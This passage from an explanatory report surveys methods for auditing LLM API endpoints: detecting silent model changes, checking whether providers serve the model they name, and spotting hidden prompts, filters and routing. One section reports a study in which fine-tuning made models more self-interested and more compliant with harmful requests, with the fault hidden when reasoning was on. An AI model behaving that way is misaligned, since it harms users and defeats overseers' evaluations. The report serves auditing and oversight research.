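The costs use GPT-4.1's prices. Log probability tracking is over 2,000 times cheaper than the algebra questions, but the evidence that it is more accurate overall is weak because their intervals overlap heavily. It also picks up smaller changes. It reliably detected the pruning of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was pruned, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

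All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The benchmark used models with at most 8 billion weights and simulated the noise from other customers' traffic, so results on large commercial models could differ.

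Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because anyone can download the weights. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

The rule for flagging a change was much stricter than in the benchmark. $S$ had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the count leaves out small updates. The method compared each 24-hour window with the one before it, so it could also have missed changes that a provider introduced gradually.

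Nobody confirmed any of the 37. The researchers wrote to four providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints return no log probabilities, so an auditor usually has to work with text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-only method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), with sensitivity similar to that of methods that use log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied for most likely, called border inputs.

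The reason it works lies in a signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a small change to the weights shifts the logit of token $i$ by an amount proportional to $v_i$. The paper shows that the ease of detecting the change from a sampled token depends on

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\, v^\top\!\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) v,$$

where $p$ is the vector of token probabilities at temperature $T$. The expression after $1/T^2$ is the variance of $v_i$ when token $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$. The number of replies an auditor needs is inversely proportional to $\mathrm{SNR}^2$. If only two tokens matter and the first has probability $p$, the formula becomes

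$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,(v_1 - v_2)^2}{T^2}.$$

At a lower temperature, dividing by $T^2$ amplifies the signal more, but the most likely token also starts to be chosen every time, which drives $p(1-p)$ towards zero. If the two logits differ by $\Delta$, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta/T}$, much faster than $T^2$ does. For $\Delta = 1$, the factor $p(1-p)/T^2$ falls from 0.20 at $T = 1$ to 0.0045 at $T = 0.1$, and to less than a millionth at $T = 0.05$. The reply is then always the same, even after a small change to the model.

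When the two logits are exactly tied, $p$ stays at one half at any temperature above zero. The factor is then $1/(4T^2)$, which rises from 0.25 at $T = 1$ to 25 at $T = 0.1$ and grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. The only exception is a change that shifts both logits by exactly the same amount, which almost no change does.

Suppose an update raises one of two tied logits by 0.05. At $T = 1$, that token's share of the replies rises from 50% to 51.2%, and an auditor would need about 25,000 replies from before the update and as many from after it to detect the change. At $T = 0.01$, the share rises to 99.3%, and the auditor needs only a handful of replies.

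Exact ties between logits should be extremely rare, since logits can take any value. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they see to limited numerical precision and to variations in how busy servers do the arithmetic, which can tip a near-tie either way. This noise makes their comparison possible, although it interferes with others.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce more than one answer. This misses some, because a prompt with two exactly tied tokens gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. Four tries each would miss fewer, but would be more efficient only if over three-quarters of the prompts were border inputs. If 1% of the prompts are border inputs, finding one takes about 400 requests. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times to see which tokens it produces.

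In its simplest form, the later check compares two sets of tokens and reports a change if a token appears in only one of them. Suppose the reference for one prompt contains both "A" and "B", and an update has broken the tie in favour of "A". Every new reply is "A", so the test reports a change because "B" is missing. But three new replies from an unchanged endpoint will also be identical a quarter of the time. The false-alarm rate is therefore 25% for one prompt and 76% for five, if a mismatch on any prompt counts as a change. Ten replies per prompt would reduce the rate for five prompts to about 1%.

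In their experiments, the researchers instead measured how far the new proportions were from the old ones and averaged this distance over the prompts. They settled on five prompts with three replies each. In the example, an auditor could flag the endpoint only if each of the five prompts gave three identical replies. An unchanged endpoint with perfect ties does that about once in 1,000 checks, so an auditor checking hourly would get eight or nine false alarms a year.

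With those 15 one-token replies, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, had an AUC of 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 for models altered by a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 of the cheaper commercial endpoints. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% when they tried 2,000 and included endpoints that always reason before answering. A separate search found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none in nearly 15,000 requests to Amazon's Bedrock service. Endpoints where none were found are not necessarily less stable. A server whose arithmetic never varied would have no border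 inputs at temperature zero, but an auditor could then treat any changed reply as evidence that the model had changed.

The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is higher than in the log probability study, but eight events are too few to conclude much from the difference.

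Together AI's public changelog explains one of the eight. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer one twice its size. This confirms that the method can detect a real change on a commercial endpoint, but a complete replacement is about the easiest change to detect. Two other endpoints changed their DeepSeek models around the time Together AI replaced the same model on its own service, which may be a coincidence.

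### What caused the change?

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time and compares the replies with an earlier batch. In trials on their own server, the researchers changed the model family, the model version, the serving software and the precision of the weights, one at a time. The monitor raised the same alarm for each of these changes at the next check, and for a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 after 18 checks.

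An alarm could mean that the provider has retrained the model, quantized it (stored its weights at lower precision to save money), changed the system prompt, or switched to new chips. When the monitor flagged an endpoint run by the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, though the model was presumably the same.

The pattern of a change sometimes helps narrow down its cause. On one endpoint in the log probability study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Retraining is very unlikely to do that, and Chauvin and colleagues attributed it to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that converts text to tokens and back. Timing can also help, since changes at several hosts of the same open model in the same week are more likely to share a cause than to be separate faults.

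A mixture of machines or settings behind one address would raise repeated alarms, much as frequent model updates would. In November 2025 Leshin and colleagues monitored several hosts of the model Kimi K2. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours, so a mixture is a plausible explanation.

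The size of a shift is a poor clue to its cause, because every kind of alteration in TinyChange can be made arbitrarily small. A light fine-tune and mild quantization may shift the probabilities after "x" by similar amounts. With an open-weight model, an auditor can quantize a private copy and check whether the same tokens' probabilities move in the same direction. A match makes quantization more plausible but rules out only the other explanations the auditor has tested. Auditors can't run this check on a closed model because they have no copy to experiment on.

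Chauvin and colleagues don't consider this much of a weakness. They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its cause, and they see their method as a cheap way for auditors to decide when to start a more expensive investigation.

### Did the model get worse?

That investigation usually has to determine whether the change did any harm, because a tiny fine-tune can set off an alarm without affecting anything users care about. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests for harm by giving both versions the same questions and looking only at those that just one version answers correctly. If quality hasn't changed, each version should be right on about half of them.

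Suppose the old and new versions of a model answer the same 5,000 questions, and on 100 of them only one version is right. The old version is right on 62 of these and the new one on 38. Accuracy has fallen by about half a percentage point, but a fair coin gives 62 or more heads in 100 tosses about 1% of the time, so the decline is probably real. Kübler and colleagues find that this test can attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation. They also recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to flip, which cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative questions. The test requires the old version's answer to every question, so an auditor who waits for an alarm before running the benchmark may be too late to collect them.

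An overall score can also hide a harmful change that affects only some traits. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but this would not have shown up in a single score across all the traits tested.

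One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it looked no different from a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful examples rose. An auditor who tests only the default setting could pass a model that misbehaves for customers who turn reasoning off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing both settings and, when a test finds no change, stating how large a change it could have missed.

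### A fault that lasted for weeks

In the summer of 2025, two bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Chauvin and colleagues, citing the postmortem Anthropic published on 17 September, note that the bugs went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 at their peak. The second bug ran from 26 August to 5 September and also affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5, according to the company notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September.

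An outside monitor might not have done better. Anthropic was not among the ten providers in the log probability study. Border inputs might have worked, but they work best when a change affects every request. Suppose a random 16% of requests reached a faulty server that always broke ties in favour of "A". The share of "A" would have risen only from 50% to 58%, and detecting that takes about 600 replies in each of the two samples being compared. Fifteen replies a day would have shown nothing unusual. If the faulty server had instead always produced a token that the healthy ones never did, 18 replies would have had a 96% chance of including it.

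Some users then accused Anthropic of deliberately serving worse models to save money. The company denied this and blamed unrelated bugs. An alarm wouldn't have settled the argument either, because a change in the replies would have been consistent with both accounts.

Some faults never show up in short queries. Between 26 March and 10 April 2026, a bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic says the bug got past its code reviews and automated tests and took over a week to track down. An outside tester could have sent "x" to Claude Code every minute without triggering it. To find it, the tester would have had to start a long task, leave it for more than an hour, and then resume it.

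## Is the endpoint serving the model it names?

Checks for changes can't show whether an endpoint ran the right model to begin with. An auditor can test this with an equality test, which checks whether the endpoint's outputs have the same distribution as those of a reference, either a trusted copy of the model or a trusted endpoint. The alternative is identification, or fingerprinting, which determines which model on a list of known models the endpoint most resembles.

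An endpoint can pass identification and still fail an equality test. In October 2026, *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) applied both checks to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter. Identification matched 92 of them to the model they claimed to serve. The equality test, which compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, flagged 22, including 18 of those 92. These 18 differed measurably from the other hosts, but no other model on the list matched them better.

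An equality test is only as reliable as its reference, and some models have no independent reference. Identification uses profiles that the auditor collected earlier, so it doesn't need a trusted copy at the time of the audit. But in its basic form it always returns one of the profiled models, even when the endpoint runs a different one, and the auditor can't tell from the result that it is wrong.

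### Comparing replies with a trusted copy

Much of the later work builds on a test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to the reference and collects several replies from each. The main simulations used 25 prompts asking for continuations of Wikipedia snippets in five languages, with about ten replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply.

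Long replies rarely repeat word for word, so the auditor can't compare how often each one occurs. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two replies have the same token. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of this count:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \bar k_{\text{reference}} + \bar k_{\text{endpoint}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{between}}.$$

The first two terms measure how similar replies are within each source, and the last measures how similar they are across sources. Suppose the reference returns "the old house" and "the old barn", while the endpoint returns "a small house" and "a small barn". The two replies from each source match in two places, and replies from different sources match in 0.5 places on average, so the statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sources ran the same model, it would average zero. A permutation test, as in log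 probability tracking, turns the statistic into a p-value.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77% against quantized and watermarked models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test detected every replacement of one model by another, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for some pairs of models.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Hosts commonly run models at 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose the connection and say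 no provider saw the results before publication.

An endpoint can fail the test even if the provider hasn't replaced the model. Perplexity's replies seemed to vary less than the reference's, which could also happen if Perplexity served the right weights at a lower temperature than the auditor requested. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers either, since distance correlated only moderately with differences in coding accuracy.

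### One reply per prompt

A provider might notice someone sending the same prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending 100 ordinary user prompts once each. The auditor's local copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times, and the test ranks the endpoint's reply among those 100 answers.

The auditor orders the replies by how unlikely their tokens are. At each token position, the local copy ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and a reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference scores. Over 100 prompts, about ten replies should land in the top tenth. If 30 do, the endpoint is probably running something else. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity,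 measures how unevenly the endpoint's replies are spread among the reference scores across all the prompts.

The paper also considers partial substitution, in which a provider sends only a share $q$ of requests to another model:

$$P_{\text{endpoint}} = (1-q)\,P_{\text{claimed}} + q\,P_{\text{substitute}}.$$

A small $q$ saves the provider less money but makes the substitution harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over all values of $q$ from 0 to 1. Against a 4-bit version of a Gemma model, the rank-based test had an average power of 39% and the MMD test 21%. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models, the rank-based test averaged 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it effectively couldn't distinguish those versions from the originals.

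The rank-based test requires the model's weights, so it works only for open-weight models, but it was less affected than the MMD test by one harmless difference. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model in every trial because the API left out the space at the start of each reply. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

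### Honest providers don't all match the reference

Hosts choose many settings that affect the text without replacing the model. They may change the temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a system prompt. A fair test therefore needs a set $\mathcal{C}$ of legitimate configurations, and its null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \; P_{\text{endpoint}} = P_c \quad \text{for some } c \in \mathcal{C},$$

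where $P_c$ is the output distribution of the named model under configuration $c$. The test may flag the endpoint only if it can reject every member of the set. Gao and colleagues' audit used a set with two members, one for each precision.

Accepting more configurations as legitimate protects more honest providers from failing the audit, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest one to pass. Statistics can't determine which configurations to accept. An auditor who accepts 4-bit weights will pass an endpoint that a stricter auditor would fail, even if both calculate correctly.

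In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the set is too small. They changed only the system message on five open models with fewer than two billion weights each. The versions included a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens, which was the longest. The weights never changed, so every substitution detected was a false positive.

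| Test | Single space | Short prompt | Long prompt | Total false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

AgentProv, Wang and colleagues' own test, is based on which tools a model uses, not on its wording. The auditor gives the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could each do it, listed in random order. Models consistently favor some tools over others, probably because of their training, and a system prompt is less likely to change these choices than to change a model's wording.

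The auditor repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times and adds up the squared differences between how often the endpoint and the reference make each choice. If the reference picks three calendars 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the endpoint picks them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time, the sum for that task is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A permutation test again sets the cut-off. AgentProv and Model Equality Testing each rejected all 630 pairings of 36 different models and none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself.

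The 7% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate. A test with a true rate of 20% would make at most one false accusation in 15 cases about one time in six. Of nine live endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one, but nobody outside the providers knows what those endpoints were running. AgentProv is also weak at detecting partial substitution. It still accepted the mixture when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini on 60% of requests.

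### Counting the odd replies

A test for partial substitution has to detect a few replies from another model without flagging legitimate changes in settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by how they affect a batch of replies. A change of temperature makes all the replies somewhat more or less likely under the named model, while partial substitution leaves most of them unaffected and adds a few that the named model would be very unlikely to write.

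The auditor needs the model's weights but only text from the endpoint. A local copy of the model reads each reply and calculates how probable each token was at a temperature $T$. The surprisal $s_t(T)$ of token $t$ is minus the logarithm of its probability. If the model wrote the reply itself, the surprisal at that position would have an expected value $H_t(T)$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2(T)$, both of which the auditor can calculate. The score of a reply with $L$ tokens is

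$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

The score measures how many standard deviations the reply's surprisal is above the average for the model's own replies. In the earlier three-token example, the probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% give surprisals of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, with an expected value of 0.83 and a variance of 0.42. If every position in a 25-token reply offered these choices, a reply with 17 of the most likely token, 6 of the middle one and 2 of the least likely would score about −0.2, which is typical of the model. A reply with 10, 8 and 7 would score about 3.5.

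Next comes temperature alignment. The auditor recalculates all the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and picks the one at which they add up to nearly zero:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_T \left| \sum_{r=1}^{N} z_r(T) \right|.$$

If an honest provider runs the model hotter than the auditor asked, this step absorbs most of the difference. The last step is to count the replies that still look odd:

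$$K = \#\{\, r : z_r(\hat T) > 3 \,\}.$$

If scores followed a bell curve, only about 0.3 of 200 replies would score above 3, but honest configurations produce more. The researchers therefore simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the number of replies above 3 that an audit exceeds at most 5% of the time, and they used the largest of these numbers as the threshold. It was 5 to 8 replies out of 200, depending on the model and reply length. If 10% of requests go to another model, about 20 of the 200 replies come from that model, so the test works only if a good share of those 20 score above 3.

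Mei and colleagues ran the test on 26 real endpoints that appeared to be honest, and its false-alarm rate did not exceed 6.9% on any of them. Without the configurations that penalise repetition, it would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies. The test flagged one host, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, so a host can still be accused if it adds a prompt that the set of configurations doesn't cover.

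The table gives the power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and were sampled at a fixed temperature, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from a third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
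| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test easily detects models from another family. The hardest substitute to detect is the previous release of the same model. When that release, Qwen3.6-27B, produced long replies on the developer's platform, the test's power never rose above 7%, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests. The same release was much easier to detect on a third-party host, so the settings a substitute runs under can matter as much as which model it is.

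Mei and colleagues calibrated Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test on the same set of configurations and found that, with short replies, both had zero power against 10% substitution. They had to adapt both tests, but Model Equality Testing also had zero power in a separate check closer to its original design, with ten replies per prompt and up to 25% substitution. Much of the power reported in the original papers came from assuming that an honest endpoint would match one particular setup.

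### Choosing from a list

An auditor who suspects a substitution will usually want to know which model the endpoint is running instead. LLMmap, by Dario Pasquini and colleagues, was an early tool for this. According to Parikh's summary, it uses eight specially written queries and a trained classifier to identify 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

Parikh's own method needs no training, only counting. It asks a model 96 questions such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give similar answers, but the exceptions tend to recur. A model that says "petrichor" where others say "lavender" is likely to say it again. The profile of each model records its answers to each question, usually eight of them. For a new set of answers, the score of model $m$ is

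$$\sum_{(c,a)} \log \frac{0.1 + n_m(c,a)}{0.1\,V_c + N_m(c)}.$$

The sum runs over the endpoint's answers, each an answer $a$ to a question $c$. In the model's profile, question $c$ has $N_m(c)$ answers, and $n_m(c,a)$ of them are $a$. $V_c$ is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave to the question. Because of the 0.1, a single answer missing from a model's profile doesn't rule that model out. The method picks the model with the highest score.

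Suppose there are two candidate models, with eight profile answers per question and $V_c = 20$, so every denominator is 10. When asked for a smell, model A answered "petrichor" six times and model B never did. When asked for a bird, A answered "robin" twice and B seven times. The endpoint now answers "petrichor" and "robin". The probability of this pair is 0.61 × 0.21 = 0.128 for model A and 0.01 × 0.71 = 0.007 for model B. The scores are the logarithms of these probabilities, −2.1 and −4.9, so the method picks A, which is about 18 times as likely as B to give these answers.

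With 94 real models, accuracy rises quickly with the number of questions. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Questions | One answer each | Two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

An added system prompt reduced accuracy by 6 to 16 points in a test on 14 of the models. This is a smaller problem than it is for equality tests, because the right model can differ somewhat from its profile and still be the closest match.

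The audit of 96 endpoints covered 13 open models and cost $7.20. The clearest of the four mismatches was an endpoint listed as serving Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers matched Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The endpoint usually gave its name as Gemma 4 when asked, and its billed token counts also matched Gemma's. The provider told Parikh that it served Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the finding, the endpoint was gone from OpenRouter.

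An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 gave answers that resembled those of the older Kimi K2. Other hosts' K2.5 endpoints did the same when Parikh turned off their reasoning, so the reasoning setting probably explains the match, although the endpoint may have been serving K2. Parikh could not resolve the remaining two cases. One endpoint was labeled DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its closest match changed from Qwen 3.8 27B to Grok 4.5 when Parikh repeated the test. The other was Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2, whose answers most resembled those of a newer Mistral release in two of three runs.

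### When the true model isn't listed

If the endpoint in the invented example had been running an unlisted model C, the method would still have picked A. Parikh acknowledges that the method assigns an unlisted model to its nearest listed relative, and did not test a way to reject such cases. Even when the method picks the claimed model, the endpoint could therefore be running an unlisted fine-tune of it.

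One remedy is to allow an "unknown" verdict. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which identifies the models inside coding agents, finds the best match and then uses a separate detector to decide whether to accept it. The auditor has to choose how strict the detector should be. In *CAPTA* (2026), another method for agents, a strict setting caught 94.5% of unlisted models but correctly identified only 89.8% of listed ones. A looser setting caught only 79.7% of unlisted models but correctly identified 98.6% of listed ones. *DistDNA* (2026) did worse, accepting about 18% of unlisted models and rejecting about 15% of listed ones.

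These error rates depend on which models the researchers left off the list. A model from an unfamiliar developer should be easier to recognise as unknown than a light fine-tune of a listed model. Endpoints with different names can also have the same fingerprint. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used one-word answers in four languages and could not distinguish a flagship endpoint sold under a proprietary brand from an open Qwen model. Similar answers are a reason to investigate whether one model derives from the other, but they don't prove that it does.

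### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (knowledge-boundary fingerprinting; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses fingerprint questions for an equality test. The questions concern facts obscure enough that models disagree, but not so obscure that the reference model keeps changing its answer. One question is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 reliably gives as 126°C. A wrong answer is just as useful if the reference model gives it consistently.

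In a trial with four models, each model repeated its own answers to its boundary questions 84–93% of the time, while the other models matched those answers 44–79% of the time. With common facts, the other models matched 78–96% of the time, so these questions do little to distinguish the models. With very obscure facts, the models repeated their own earlier answers less than half the time.

The auditor first asks the reference all the questions again to measure how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed on about 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3%. Because such a small count gives an uncertain estimate, the test uses the 99% upper confidence limit, about 4.4%, as the mismatch rate for an endpoint that serves the model it names. It then flags an endpoint if at least that many mismatches would occur less than 5% of the time at this rate, which here means 16 or more out of 224.

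The test detected all 155 substitutions that might appeal to a reseller, such as a cheaper model in place of an expensive one, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Fang and colleagues then varied role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents on five models. In 30 cases where the endpoint served the model it named, their test raised no false alarms, while Model Equality Testing raised 29 and LLMmap 19. As with the rank-based test, AgentProv and API-TAIL, the people who designed the test also ran the comparison, so its margin over the other methods may be smaller in an independent evaluation.

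None of the nine endpoints with quantized models failed the test, so it can't be used to enforce a promise of full precision. It is also less sensitive to partial substitution than API-TAIL. After two rounds of questions, it had a 95% chance of detecting substitution only once the provider sent between 15% and 55% of requests to a different model, depending on the pair of models.

The test needs no weights, however, because the reference can be the developer's official API. This makes it suitable for checking companies that resell closed models. Fang and colleagues tested 28 such endpoints on six platforms and flagged seven, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also compares text from a reseller with text from a trusted endpoint, using five prompts and 250 requests per audit. The method can estimate which model was substituted and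 for what share of requests, provided that the substitute is on its list of candidates and the share stays constant.

### What a pass means

Passing the test means that an endpoint is consistent with the named model for the prompts and dates the auditor used, within the test's sensitivity. It does not prove that the endpoint runs the same weights. API-TAIL's set of legitimate configurations includes some 4-bit versions, so an endpoint with heavily compressed weights can pass by design.

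When an endpoint passes, a useful report therefore states what the test would probably have caught. For API-TAIL with long replies, one audit of 200 requests has a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution by the third-party version of Qwen3.6-27B. Three independent audits would raise that to 97%, but they would still rarely detect substitution by the version on the developer's platform.

For a closed model, what an auditor can check depends on who else serves it. If a reseller offers the model, the auditor can compare the reseller's endpoint with the developer's. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter, and all nine matched. The result supports OpenRouter's claim to pass requests on to the right models, but the comparison can't test whether OpenAI's own endpoint serves the models it names, because it uses that endpoint as the reference.

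If only the developer serves the model, no independent reference exists. The auditor can compare the endpoint with its earlier replies or with a profile, but both came from the same developer, so a developer that had served a cheaper model under the name since launch would pass either check. The Mistral mismatch was found because Mistral Small 3.2 is an open model that other hosts also serve. Even then, Parikh couldn't tell whether Mistral was serving a newer release or had only added text to the prompt.

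## Are there hidden prompts, filters or routing around the model?

A provider can run the model it names and still change what callers get by adding text to their prompts, blocking some requests or sending some to another model. This is hard to detect. For example, suppose two companies' services both answer "I can't help with that." to every request for attack code. Company A trained its model to refuse. Company B's model would write the code, but a filter reads each prompt first and returns the refusal.

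Let $F$ be the set of prompts that B's filter blocks, $r$ the refusal sentence and $P_M$ the output distribution of B's model. B's service then has the distribution

$$P_B(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in F \text{ and } y = r, \\ 0 & \text{if } x \in F \text{ and } y \neq r, \\ P_M(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \notin F. \end{cases}$$

Suppose service A runs a single model with no filter, while service B filters the output of a model that writes attack code. If both services have the same distribution of responses to every prompt, an auditor can't tell which one has the filter, however many prompts they send. Real training is unlikely to produce such a perfect match, but an auditor who has never seen either model on its own doesn't know which differences to look for. The distinction matters for safety because B can switch its filter off for selected customers, and anyone who steals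 B's weights gets a model that writes attack code.

Under some assumptions, an auditor could tell the model's refusals from a filter's. Suppose the auditor knows that any filter reads only the prompt and always makes the same decision about the same prompt. If a borderline request then gets 30 refusals in 100 tries, the model itself must sometimes be refusing, because the filter would block all 100 tries or none. This reasoning fails if the filter also reads the model's answers, because it might have blocked 30 of them.

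The auditor can also run a private copy of an open-weight model. If the copy always answers prompts that the endpoint always refuses, the published weights alone don't explain the refusals, but a filter, an added prompt or a fine-tune could.

Side channels, meaning information other than the answer itself, can give more direct evidence. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request before any output, the response has no content and lists zero output tokens, whereas a model that writes its own refusal uses some. The response usually also names the classifier's category. A missing category doesn't prove that the model itself refused, because Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value for refusals that fit no named category.

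OpenAI's API can return an error with the code "cyber_policy", sometimes partway through an answer. The checks depend partly on the customer's contract, since OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain.

A label like this is good evidence of a filter, since a provider has little reason to invent one. A missing label is much weaker evidence that there is no filter, because the provider decides which labels to send.

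### Text the caller didn't send

Added prompts can show up on the bill. Callers pay for input tokens, and they know what they sent. For an open-weight model, they can work out the expected count with the public tokenizer and the chat template, which is the set of markers the model expects around each message. The difference is

$$\text{surplus} = \text{billed} - \text{expected} = \text{added text that is billed} - \text{template text left out}.$$

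Wang and colleagues used this method to scan 75 open-weight chat endpoints on OpenRouter. They sent each endpoint very short messages, three times each, and compared the reported token counts with the official template's. The counts didn't match on 44% of the endpoints.

That figure is much higher than the share with hidden prompts, because it also includes endpoints that billed fewer tokens than expected and endpoints whose counts changed from call to call. Only nine endpoints had a constant surplus: 25 tokens for Llama 3.2 3B, 12 for Mixtral 8x22B, 7 for Gemma 3n E4B, 6 for Hunyuan A13B and one for each of the other five. One token is too short for an instruction, but a single added space was enough to make some equality tests wrongly flag honest providers.

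Even the surplus of 25 may have a harmless explanation. The official template for recent Llama models inserts a few words about the current date and the training cutoff date. Wang and colleagues excluded these words from the expected count because hosts may legitimately omit them, so a host that kept them would show a surplus without having added anything of its own.

Parikh compared the number of tokens each endpoint billed with the most common count among other hosts of the same model. Of 95 endpoints, 19 billed more than their peers, but 15 of these gave answers matching the model they claimed to serve. Billing for extra tokens is therefore poor evidence that a provider has replaced the model.

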